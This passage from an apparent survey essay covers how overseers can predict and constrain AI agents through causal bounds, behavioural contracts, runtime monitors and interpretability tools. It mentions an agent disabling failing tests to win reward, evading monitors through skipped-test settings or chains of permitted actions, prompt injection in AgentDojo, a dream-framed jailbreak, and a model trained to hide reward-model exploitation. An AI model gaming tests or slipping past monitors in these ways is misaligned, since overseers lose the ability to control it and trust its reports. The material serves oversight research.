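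The medical example has no further context, so q equals p and the denominators are 1. Treatment 1 worked for both types whose pressure was already 1, so its worst case is 0.4. Treatment 0 worked for one of them, so its best case is 0.2 + 0.6, or 0.8. The difference, 0.4 − 0.8, is −0.4, which isn't enough to rule out treatment 0. The same calculation for ruling out treatment 1 gives 0.2 − 1, or −0.8, which isn't enough either.

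The overseer would do better if most patients already had a blood pressure of 1. Suppose 90 percent did, and that among them treatment 1 worked for 80 percent and treatment 0 for 30 percent. The worst case for treatment 1 would be 0.72, and the best case for treatment 0 would be 0.27 + 0.10, or 0.37, so the AI would have to choose treatment 1. When p is the same for both actions and the overseer has no further context, it can rule out an action only if p is more than one half.

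Past cases where the variable had the new value may be a poor guide, because they may also differ from other cases in other ways. Suppose the company wants to know what its coding agent will do if nobody reviews its patches. If reviewers have skipped only trivial tickets, the company can learn little from those tickets about how the agent expects unreviewed work to turn out on difficult ones. Data from experiments helps more. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds are tighter when the agent is also grounded in environments where somebody has already fixed some of the relevant variables.

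### When nobody says what has changed

An overseer may know that something will be different but not how. Suppose the medical AI learns only that blood pressure works differently at a new hospital. By Theorem 3, the overseer then can't rule out any action, whatever the record contains.

When the second drug fixed everybody's pressure at 1, types 1 and 4 kept their usual pressure, so their past results still applied. An unspecified change might instead switch everyone's usual pressure, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. No patient's past result would then have to hold, and the AI's model could predict anything about the new results. One model that fits the record predicts that treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 never does, while another predicts the reverse.

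Some information about the new environment helps, but it may not be enough. If the AI also learns that 90 percent of patients at the new hospital have a blood pressure of 1, the lower bound on treatment 1's advantage rises from −1 to −0.55. The bound is still negative, so the overseer can't rule out treatment 0.

The bounds become wider if the assumptions hold only roughly. In the earlier case where the second drug fixes the pressure, Bellot and colleagues let the AI's probabilities differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1. The lower bound on treatment 1's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI instead pursues its own idea of health, which is satisfied at least 90 percent of the time when the patient does well, the bound is −0.64. If the overseer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the observed one, the record is useless.

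More thinking doesn't remove these limits. An overseer as capable as the agent, with the same record, might settle on the first model while the agent acts on the second. Evidence that the record lacks would help. For example, running a copy of the medical AI on a patient with the second drug would reveal its choice. The theorems don't cover an overseer that can do this.

### Whether models have stable preferences

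Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent has one fixed goal and pursues it consistently. Language models often appear to do so when researchers ask them to choose between pairs of outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven models. The rankings predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices.

They then tested whether the rankings predicted anything else. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the work won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the prompts preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

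The models could do better work. When the prompt urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time. The models may not have taken the sponsor's promise seriously, but they didn't ignore the stated consequences altogether. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work for which the prompt gave no consequence. An overseer could therefore know very well how a model ranks outcomes and still misjudge how hard it would work for them.

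The rankings are less orderly than they look. Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that models have coherent values, and that larger models' values are more coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) by making outcomes gradually better. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

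The average pass rate was 59.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest at 80.1 percent. Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Nano scored 58.2 percent with reasoning, while the larger standard GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 percent without it. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. A simple statistical model based on how desirable each version was and what the alternative was still predicted held-back choices with an average AUROC of 0.92. An overseer can therefore use a model's preferences to forecast most choices of this kind, but shouldn't treat them as a perfectly consistent ranking.

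How well preferences predict an agent's behavior also depends on where the overseer learns about them. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had models play three games in which a player's own gain conflicts with the good of the group or the environment. Preferences estimated from play in one game helped predict play in the others, but preferences measured with standard economic tests did not consistently predict how the models played.

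Along with a model's goals, the method estimates how often the model looks only one step ahead, repeats its last move or chooses at random. An overseer who assumed that the model always chose the best action for its goals might mistake poor planning for selfishness. This suggests inferring the coding agent's goals from its record on similar tickets, with allowance for mistakes, rather than from a questionnaire about its values.

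### Systematic and erratic errors

A goal is most useful for predicting an agent whose failures are as consistent as its successes. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in a blog post that an AI's failures might not be this consistent. The AI could steadily pursue the wrong goal, but it could also be a "hot mess" that, like people often do, pursues no consistent goal.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study of which Sohl-Dickstein is a co-author, turned this into a measurement. They ran models many times on the same tasks and split the error into two parts:

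error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour changes from one run to the next. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

Suppose two coding agents each fail an average of two tests out of ten. The first always fails the same two, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a 20 percent chance of failing each test. For each test, the squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04, and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.8. An overseer can learn from the record which tests the first agent will fail, but only how often the second agent will fail each test.

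Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question or task. The longer attempts were more erratic but about as accurate as the shorter ones.

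Larger models were not consistently more or less erratic. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and somewhat more erratic on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably.

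In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the measure doesn't show how often a model fails. A model that rarely makes a mistake can score as highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. This is a fair objection to the name. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence is the pass rate, so an agent that improves from 20 to 80 percent becomes four times as "incoherent". In the discussion below the critique, one of the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name.

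Sohl-Dickstein replied that the effect of model size is complicated but the effect of task length is extremely robust. The objection about the name doesn't undermine that result, and task length matters most to an overseer of coding agents. But Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, so we don't know whether the effect is as strong in today's models, which can work for much longer.

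If an agent's errors are mostly erratic, the overseer can reduce them by combining several attempts. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Combining attempts works for answers, or for patches that nobody has installed yet, but not for irreversible actions such as deleting customer records.

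The tasks in the study also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the models' training rewarded roughly what its designers wanted. They expect systematic errors to dominate in capable models when training rewards something else. For example, if training rewarded the coding agent for passing tests, the agent might disable a failing test whenever it couldn't fix the fault. An overseer could predict this after identifying the agent's real goal, but would be wrong each time if they assumed that it wanted working logins.

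## Behavioural contracts: limiting what the agent may do

An overseer can be sure that an agent won't edit a test file it has no permission to change, even if the overseer has misjudged the agent's goal. A behavioural contract extends this idea to rules that depend on circumstances, such as a ban on editing tests until a reviewer approves the edit. The overseer then needs to predict only whether the agent will stay within the stated bounds, rather than what it will do.

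Enforcing a contract suits an overseer that is no more capable than the agent, because checking a rule is often much easier than choosing an action. For example, a program that enforces a ban on unapproved edits only has to keep track of whether approval has arrived. Enforcement also restricts a contrarian agent, which can still defy a forecast but only by doing something the contract allows.

### Assumptions and guarantees

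Engineers who design machines controlled by software often use assume-guarantee contracts, and Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, adapt them to AI agents. The assumptions describe the agent's surroundings. The guarantees describe what the agent must do as long as the assumptions hold. A contract for the login ticket might contain these assumptions:

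- The ticket comes from an employee with the authority to request the change.
- The test server reports the real results of the tests.

And these guarantees:

- The agent never opens the file that holds the passwords.
- It never edits a test file before a reviewer has approved the edit.
- It never submits a patch unless all the tests have passed since its last change to the code.
- After changing the login code, it eventually writes a note for the support team.

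Let A be the set of possible runs in which the assumptions hold, and G the set in which the guarantees hold. The agent complies if every run it can produce is either in G or outside A. If it opens the password file while both assumptions hold, it has broken the contract. If the test server reports false passes and the agent submits a broken patch, the agent has not broken the contract, because the guarantees apply only while the assumptions hold. The company is then unprotected, so the overseer has to watch the assumptions too. ContrAgent, the system Xiao and colleagues built, can withhold from the agent a tool result that would break an assumption.

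A contract can allow more than one way of doing the work. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a class of acceptable outcomes that includes solving the problem, declining with reasons and passing the problem to someone else. The overseer can check that a result belongs to this class without predicting which result it will be.

### Proofs that come with the action

A similar problem arises when an operating system receives a program from an unknown source. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed a solution called proof-carrying code.

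1. The operating system publishes a safety policy, which might say what parts of memory a program may use.
2. The program's author supplies the code together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The operating system checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The checker can be simple and fast because the code's author has to find the proof. For example, an overseer could ask the coding agent to prove that its new login code never writes to the table of passwords. The agent might need hours to find a proof, but the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before. The overseer doesn't have to trust the agent or be as clever as it is. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the overseer can reject every patch that lacks a valid proof, including some that are safe.

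A proof covers only what the policy states, so a patch that provably leaves the passwords alone may still fail to fix the login. Some requirements, such as a rule that patches must be easy to maintain, are too vague for a formal proof, so the overseer needs another method for them, such as judging a debate between models. Proving in advance which commands a language model will choose is also much harder than proving something about a finished patch. For rules about the agent's conduct, the overseer can instead check each command as the agent issues it.

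### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. Such a monitor can observe what the program has done and is about to do, but not what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce only rules that meet three conditions.

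- Each run complies or fails by itself, without comparison to other runs. A ban on leaking information doesn't meet this condition, because whether a message reveals a password depends on whether the message would have been different if the password had been.
- Later steps can't excuse an earlier violation, since the run might end before they happen.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

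Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state where it allows both actions. Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, where it halts the program if the program tries to send a message. The guarantee about test files works the same way, with the reviewer's approval moving the monitor from a strict state to a permissive one.

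The guarantee about the support note is different. The agent could always write the note later, so a monitor can never detect that it has broken the rule. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has been paid. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can still do nothing.

A deadline turns a rule that the agent must eventually do something into a rule that it must never pass a certain point without having done it. The company could require that the agent never run more than 20 commands after changing the login code without writing the note, and a monitor could enforce that by halting the agent at the limit. A deadline of 20 minutes wouldn't work, because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the agent. Token limits have a similar weakness. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that nobody knows how many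 tokens a model call has used until the call finishes, so a monitor can prevent the next call but can't stop the current one from exceeding the limit.

Halting the agent doesn't get the note written, even when there is a deadline. An agent that does nothing obeys every prohibition, so an overseer who measures only violations would give it a perfect score.

A monitor also depends on its definition of the forbidden action. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule has to cover them all. Our coding agent could leave a test file untouched but change a setting so that the software skips it. *VIGIL* (2026) describes violations that no check on a single action can catch, because each action is permitted and only the sequence breaks the rule. For example, the agent might copy a customer's record into a log file and later publish the log.

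### Monitors in practice

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. Written procedures forbid some of the requests. They compared ContrAgent with putting the procedure in the agent's prompt and with having a second language model check each action. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, which took a median of 1.96 seconds per task with no safeguard.

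| Safeguard | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model checks each action | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The second model blocked as many forbidden requests as ContrAgent, but it also stopped most of the legitimate ones. With a weaker agent, the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden requests, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent, because its verdicts don't depend on the agent's ability. The test favoured ContrAgent, though, because the researchers built the contracts from the same procedures that determined the right answers, and most companies don't have such complete rules.

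The checks take little time. *AgentSpec* (2025), which introduced a language for writing such rules, measured an average of 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate the rules for coding agents whose runs lasted about 25 seconds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports less than 10 milliseconds per action.

Contracts can also show that an apparently successful agent is breaking rules. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service conversations from another benchmark, τ²-bench, which scores only the final state of the database. Claude 3.7 completed between 25 and 60 percent of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the field. It completed no task on all four attempts without breaking a rule. But 97 to 99 percent of its successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn. To judge how serious a violation rate is, an overseer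 needs to know which rules the agent broke.

### Long runs and several agents

When a monitor can't enforce a rule, the overseer can estimate how often the agent follows it. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, separate hard rules, which the agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break if it recovers within a set number of turns. They require the agent to get through a whole session without a hard violation with at least a stated probability. To estimate that probability to within ε, with a chance of at most α of a larger error, a standard formula calls for

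ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

sessions. With 95 percent confidence, that is about 184 sessions for an accuracy of 10 percentage points and about 18,445 for 1 point. The result applies only to the version of the model that the overseer tested and to the same mix of tasks.

Measuring whole sessions matters because small risks add up. If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. For that chance to fall to 1 percent, the chance at each step would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

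Real steps are seldom independent. An agent that has misread a ticket may break the same rule repeatedly, so its violations are concentrated in a few runs. A rate of 0.1 percent per step means an average of one violation per 1,000-step run, but the overseer can't infer from that rate alone how many runs break the contract. It could be every run, if each contains exactly one violation, or only one run in 1,000, if the agent breaks the rule at every step of that run.

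Contracts can also connect several agents. Suppose a second agent installs the patches that the coding agent writes. Its contract assumes that every patch has passed the tests, and the coding agent's contract guarantees this. Bhardwaj and colleagues add three conditions. The coding agent's output must have a form the second agent can use. The coding agent must not be allowed to do anything the second agent's contract prohibits. After the coding agent recovers from a mistake, its output must still meet the second agent's assumptions.

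Even if these conditions hold, multiplying the probabilities assumes that, after a good handover, the second agent's compliance doesn't depend on the first's. For two agents that each comply 95 percent of the time and a handover that works 99 percent of the time, the product is about 89 percent. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the assumption of independence on 18,000 two-agent tasks, which a fixed program scored. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks where at least one did.

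When two agents tend to fail on the same tasks, multiplying their success rates underestimates the reliability of a chain in which both must succeed. If the second agent is a backup, such as a second checker that misses the same faults as the first, assuming that failures are independent overestimates reliability. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap in failures. Using one from a different company made no further significant difference, which fits the small gap that Gorbett and colleagues found between model families.

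An overseer who cannot assume that the agents fail independently may be able to guarantee very little. If four agents each comply 75 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all four comply on about 32 percent of tasks. But each could fail on a different quarter of the tasks, and then the chain would never succeed. The most reliable way to measure the chain's compliance rate is to run the whole chain and count how often it complies.

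### Model specifications as informal contracts

Developers also publish rules for their models in ordinary prose. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls OpenAI's Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. Both documents work like contracts, but a simple program can't check most of their clauses, so researchers usually ask a language model to judge compliance.

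Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading. The prompts were everyday requests without tricks and didn't cover agents at work. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation comes up.

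Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested each rule with four prompts, the last of which pressured the model to break it. GPT-4o broke the hard constraints in OpenAI's specification, meaning those with words such as "must", on 58 of 160 prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution on none of 88 prompts, and a Claude Sonnet model broke them on 3 of 87. Part of the difference comes from the documents, since both Claude models broke about 19 percent of the hard constraints in OpenAI's. On a smaller set of the same prompts, GPT-5.5, a much newer model, still broke 31.7 percent, compared with 41.5 percent for GPT-4o.

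These rates depend heavily on which model judges the answers. When Rhodes and Singer had three models judge a sample of GPT-4o's answers, its violation rate was 35.0, 22.5 or 42.5 percent, depending on the judge. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed from one judge to another. An overseer can therefore use such a test to choose the more compliant of two agents, but not to predict how often that agent will break a rule.

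Weaker models seem to follow prohibitions more reliably than duties. In *TenetBench* (2026), which uses Russian professional codes of ethics, the eleven lower-scoring models followed prohibitions on 28.7 percent of tasks and duties on only 14.3 percent. The top three followed both about equally well, at 73.1 and 70.5 percent. Schneider's result doesn't explain this gap, because it is about what a monitor can enforce. But if a company used a weaker model, the monitor couldn't enforce a duty such as writing the support note, and the model would probably be less likely to follow it.

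Clauses can also contradict each other. As *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) explains, each section of OpenAI's specification has a level of authority, and the section with the higher level takes precedence in a conflict. This ranking doesn't settle conflicts within a level. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. Some put the instruction to assume good intentions in conflict with safety rules, so a model breaks a principle whether it answers or refuses a request that could serve research or cause harm.

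Disagreement between models helped to locate such problems. When five OpenAI models gave similar answers, the judges found fault with all five in 0.7 percent of cases, compared with 9.7 percent when the answers differed most. The three judges also often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In response to a request for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, a model wrote a course that one judge accepted because nothing in it was false and another rejected because the omissions made it inaccurate. When competent judges read a clause differently, an overseer can't rely on it to predict what an agent will do.

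### Harm that the contract leaves out

The main objection to contracts is that an agent can obey every clause and still do harm. Suppose the coding agent fixes the login by deleting apostrophes from names, so that a customer called O'Neil can now open Oneil's account. The agent hasn't touched the passwords or the tests, all the tests pass, and it has written its note to the support team.

ContrAgent's failures show that this problem occurs in practice. In AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in emails and other material that the agent reads, ContrAgent cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7 to 11.1 percent. Across all the models tested, 82 percent of the attacks it missed involved no malicious use of a tool. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others got it to put something harmful in its reply. The remaining 18 percent used tools, but with values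 that the contract treated as legitimate. Even an overseer as capable as the agent has this problem, because it has to think in advance of every harmful route the agent might come across.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) partly addresses this by setting rules for effects as well as actions. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the unacceptable effects. A verifier then has to prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or give a bound on the probability that it does. The company could specify that no customer may open another's account. If the world model included how the software matches names to accounts, the verifier could reject the patch even without a rule about apostrophes.

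The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the billing program also uses customers' names but the world model omits this, the verifier can't detect harm to the bills. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. But a cautious model treats many harmless actions as possibly harmful, so the verifier will block useful work. Predicting well on average isn't enough either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) points out that errors in what a system observes or remembers can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic and cites learned world models whose error researchers can measure, but it presents the full combination of learning and verification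 as a future goal.

The approach is most promising for something like a login system, where the company can list every program that uses a customer's name. It is much harder to apply when effects depend on how people react. Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to specify which effects to forbid. The model could reveal an unexpected way for one customer to open another's account, but only if the company had included that harm in the specification.

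## Summaries of the agent's internal states

The agent's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, might give an overseer some warning of harm that no contract covers. They may contain information that the agent never writes down, such as a suspicion that the login ticket is a test. An interpretability summary is a short description, usually in words, of what the activations represent. A company that rents its agent would have to ask the developer for a summary.

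A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers have built tools that translate whole vectors.

### Lists of features

A sparse autoencoder represents a vector as a mixture of a few features, each a direction in the space of possible vectors.

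1. It scores the vector against a dictionary of features, often tens of thousands of them.
2. It keeps the highest scores, perhaps 16 or 50, and sets the rest to zero.
3. It adds up the chosen directions in proportion to their scores, which gives an approximation of the original vector.

Training adjusts the dictionary to make the approximation as close as possible. The features have no names, so another model reads the passages where each feature is most active and writes a description of it, such as "failing software tests". For each token, the overseer gets a list of active features and their descriptions.

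The list can contain only features that are in the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that dictionaries have unpredictable gaps and that features can be hard to interpret. A concept that rarely appears in the training text may have no feature.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short list but trains it for prediction. An encoder picks 16 of 32,768 concepts for each token. The decoder, a modified copy of the agent, receives only those concepts and a question, which it answers in words. To train the pair, the researchers cut web text into pieces of 16 tokens. The agent reads two pieces in a row, the encoder converts its activations on the second into concepts, and the decoder predicts the third. The researchers then train the decoder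 further on questions about what the agent assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

In one test, a prompt tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder recognised the dangerous action half the time, while every other method, including asking Llama itself, did so less than 30 percent of the time. But the limit of 16 concepts can discard too much information. With a different trick, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate. The concepts also stopped improving after roughly 100 million tokens of training data.

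Because the decoder receives so few concepts, an overseer can check what an answer was based on. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, about half the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 refusals, a concept related to law was among the most active. This is good evidence that Llama represented legal concerns, but it doesn't show that they caused the refusals.

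### Answers and descriptions in words

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by fine-tuning a copy of the agent. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add one of the agent's vectors, v, to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder:

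h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The oracle trains on about a million examples, in which it answers questions about instructions the agent received, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or supplies the words that came before or after the activations.

Activation oracles often guess, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists invented details and vague answers among their main faults. An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. In that case, an overseer who has the transcript learns nothing new. Better training raised the overall score on the researchers' own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Checking whether repeated answers agree also helps. In a test with secret words, the oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time. When the researchers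 kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but only 19.4 percent of cases had such an answer.

An oracle can also take a hint from the question. An overseer who asks whether the agent thinks the user is Russian has suggested an answer. A natural-language autoencoder avoids this because nobody asks it a question. It consists of two modified copies of the agent, a verbaliser that turns a vector h into a few paragraphs of text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them together to make ĥ match h, and measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

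1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

Here h̄ is the average vector and E means the average over many cases. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average vector, and 1 means it is perfect. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train them on another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking about while reading each text. This raises the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a good reconstruction, then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

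The tool helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. An overseer who had read the descriptions could have predicted that changing the drink would make no difference.

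Many statements in these descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's statements about the theme of a text were plausible, but only 24 percent of its statements about details were. The same study trained two autoencoders on a small, older model, one starting from ordinary guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. Their final reconstruction scores were nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.68, even though a judge found 7.6 percent of the first autoencoder's statements plausible and only 0.7 percent of the second's. A good reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee that the text is true. One possible reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough to reconstruct much of the vector.

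Cost is another problem because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each vector. If the coding agent produces 100,000 tokens on a ticket, describing the vector at every token takes 50 million tokens. At $40 per million, that costs $2,000, compared with $20 for running a copy of the agent on the ticket. An overseer can sample tokens instead, but may miss the important moment. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response in a blackmail test, they detected the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model openly wrote it.

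### Auditing games

Researchers often evaluate these tools with auditing games. They train a model to have a secret or a hidden motive, then see whether an auditor can discover it. The auditor may be a person, an oracle asked a single question, or an AI agent that can talk to the model and use tools.

In one game, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of a Gemma model, each trained to help the user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another game, a Llama model secretly followed instructions it received in code. The oracle identified these 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. In a third game, about a user's gender, it also beat the earlier interpretability methods. But in one of the three games, the oracle did worse than the best method that needed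 no access to activations, which was to have the model continue a text beginning "The secret is".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a harder game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training text included an invented research paper about 52 errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it found that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

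Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors using these autoencoders won 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the training data. Auditors without them won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as one involving chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

The natural-language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of habits that the auditors found. An overseer who knows the motive may work out some of the habits, but to predict the model's next recipe, they would also need to know that it adds chocolate. The result also depended on which layer the researchers read the activations from. An autoencoder trained on a later layer described particular habits without mentioning reward models.

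### Testing the tools on ordinary behaviour

Researchers plant the behaviours in auditing games. *Would this change your answer?* describes CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that finds surprising behaviour nobody planned and tests what causes it.

1. The researchers give the agent thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sample 30 responses to each.
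2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of the responses. It writes a yes-or-no question that another model will use to recognise the behaviour in every later response.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, it samples 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep the investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

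Gemma 3 27B had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only 1 of 30.

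When further edits changed the parameter names to "upper" and "lower", Gemma made the mistake in about 57 percent of responses. With "range" and "offset", it did so in about 20 percent. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did still left the error rate at 73 percent, and removing the rest of the script made little difference. Gemma evidently treated the parameters as the limits of the range because of their names. An overseer who knew this could predict similar mistakes with other functions.

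The researchers then tested whether interpretability tools help an overseer predict the results of such edits. They turned the experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They used edits that had changed the rate by 50 points or more for true claims, and edits that had changed it by no more than 15 for false ones. They removed claims about vague causes, results they couldn't reproduce and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

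An overseer model read the transcript and gave the probability that each claim was true. In the other conditions, it could also use one of the tools up to five times. It could not run or alter the agent, since that would come close to doing the experiment it was supposed to predict. These are the AUROC scores for the claims about Gemma:

| Overseer | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
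|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any overseer's predictions, and two made Gemini's significantly worse. The tools also didn't help Opus 4.8 when the agent was Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and tokens, had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, and restored all the claims they had removed, but none of these changes helped. They did not test predictive concept decoders.

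The overseers in this experiment were much more capable than the agents. An overseer only as capable as the agent might understand less from the transcript and so benefit more from a tool. It might also be worse at ignoring false descriptions, as Gemini seems to have been.

### Why the tools didn't help

The tools' output usually described both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The researchers checked this for the natural-language autoencoder on 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The descriptions that the overseer had chosen to read stated the causal link for only 3 of these claims, or 0.6 percent. Reading every token in the transcript would have raised this to only 1.2 percent.

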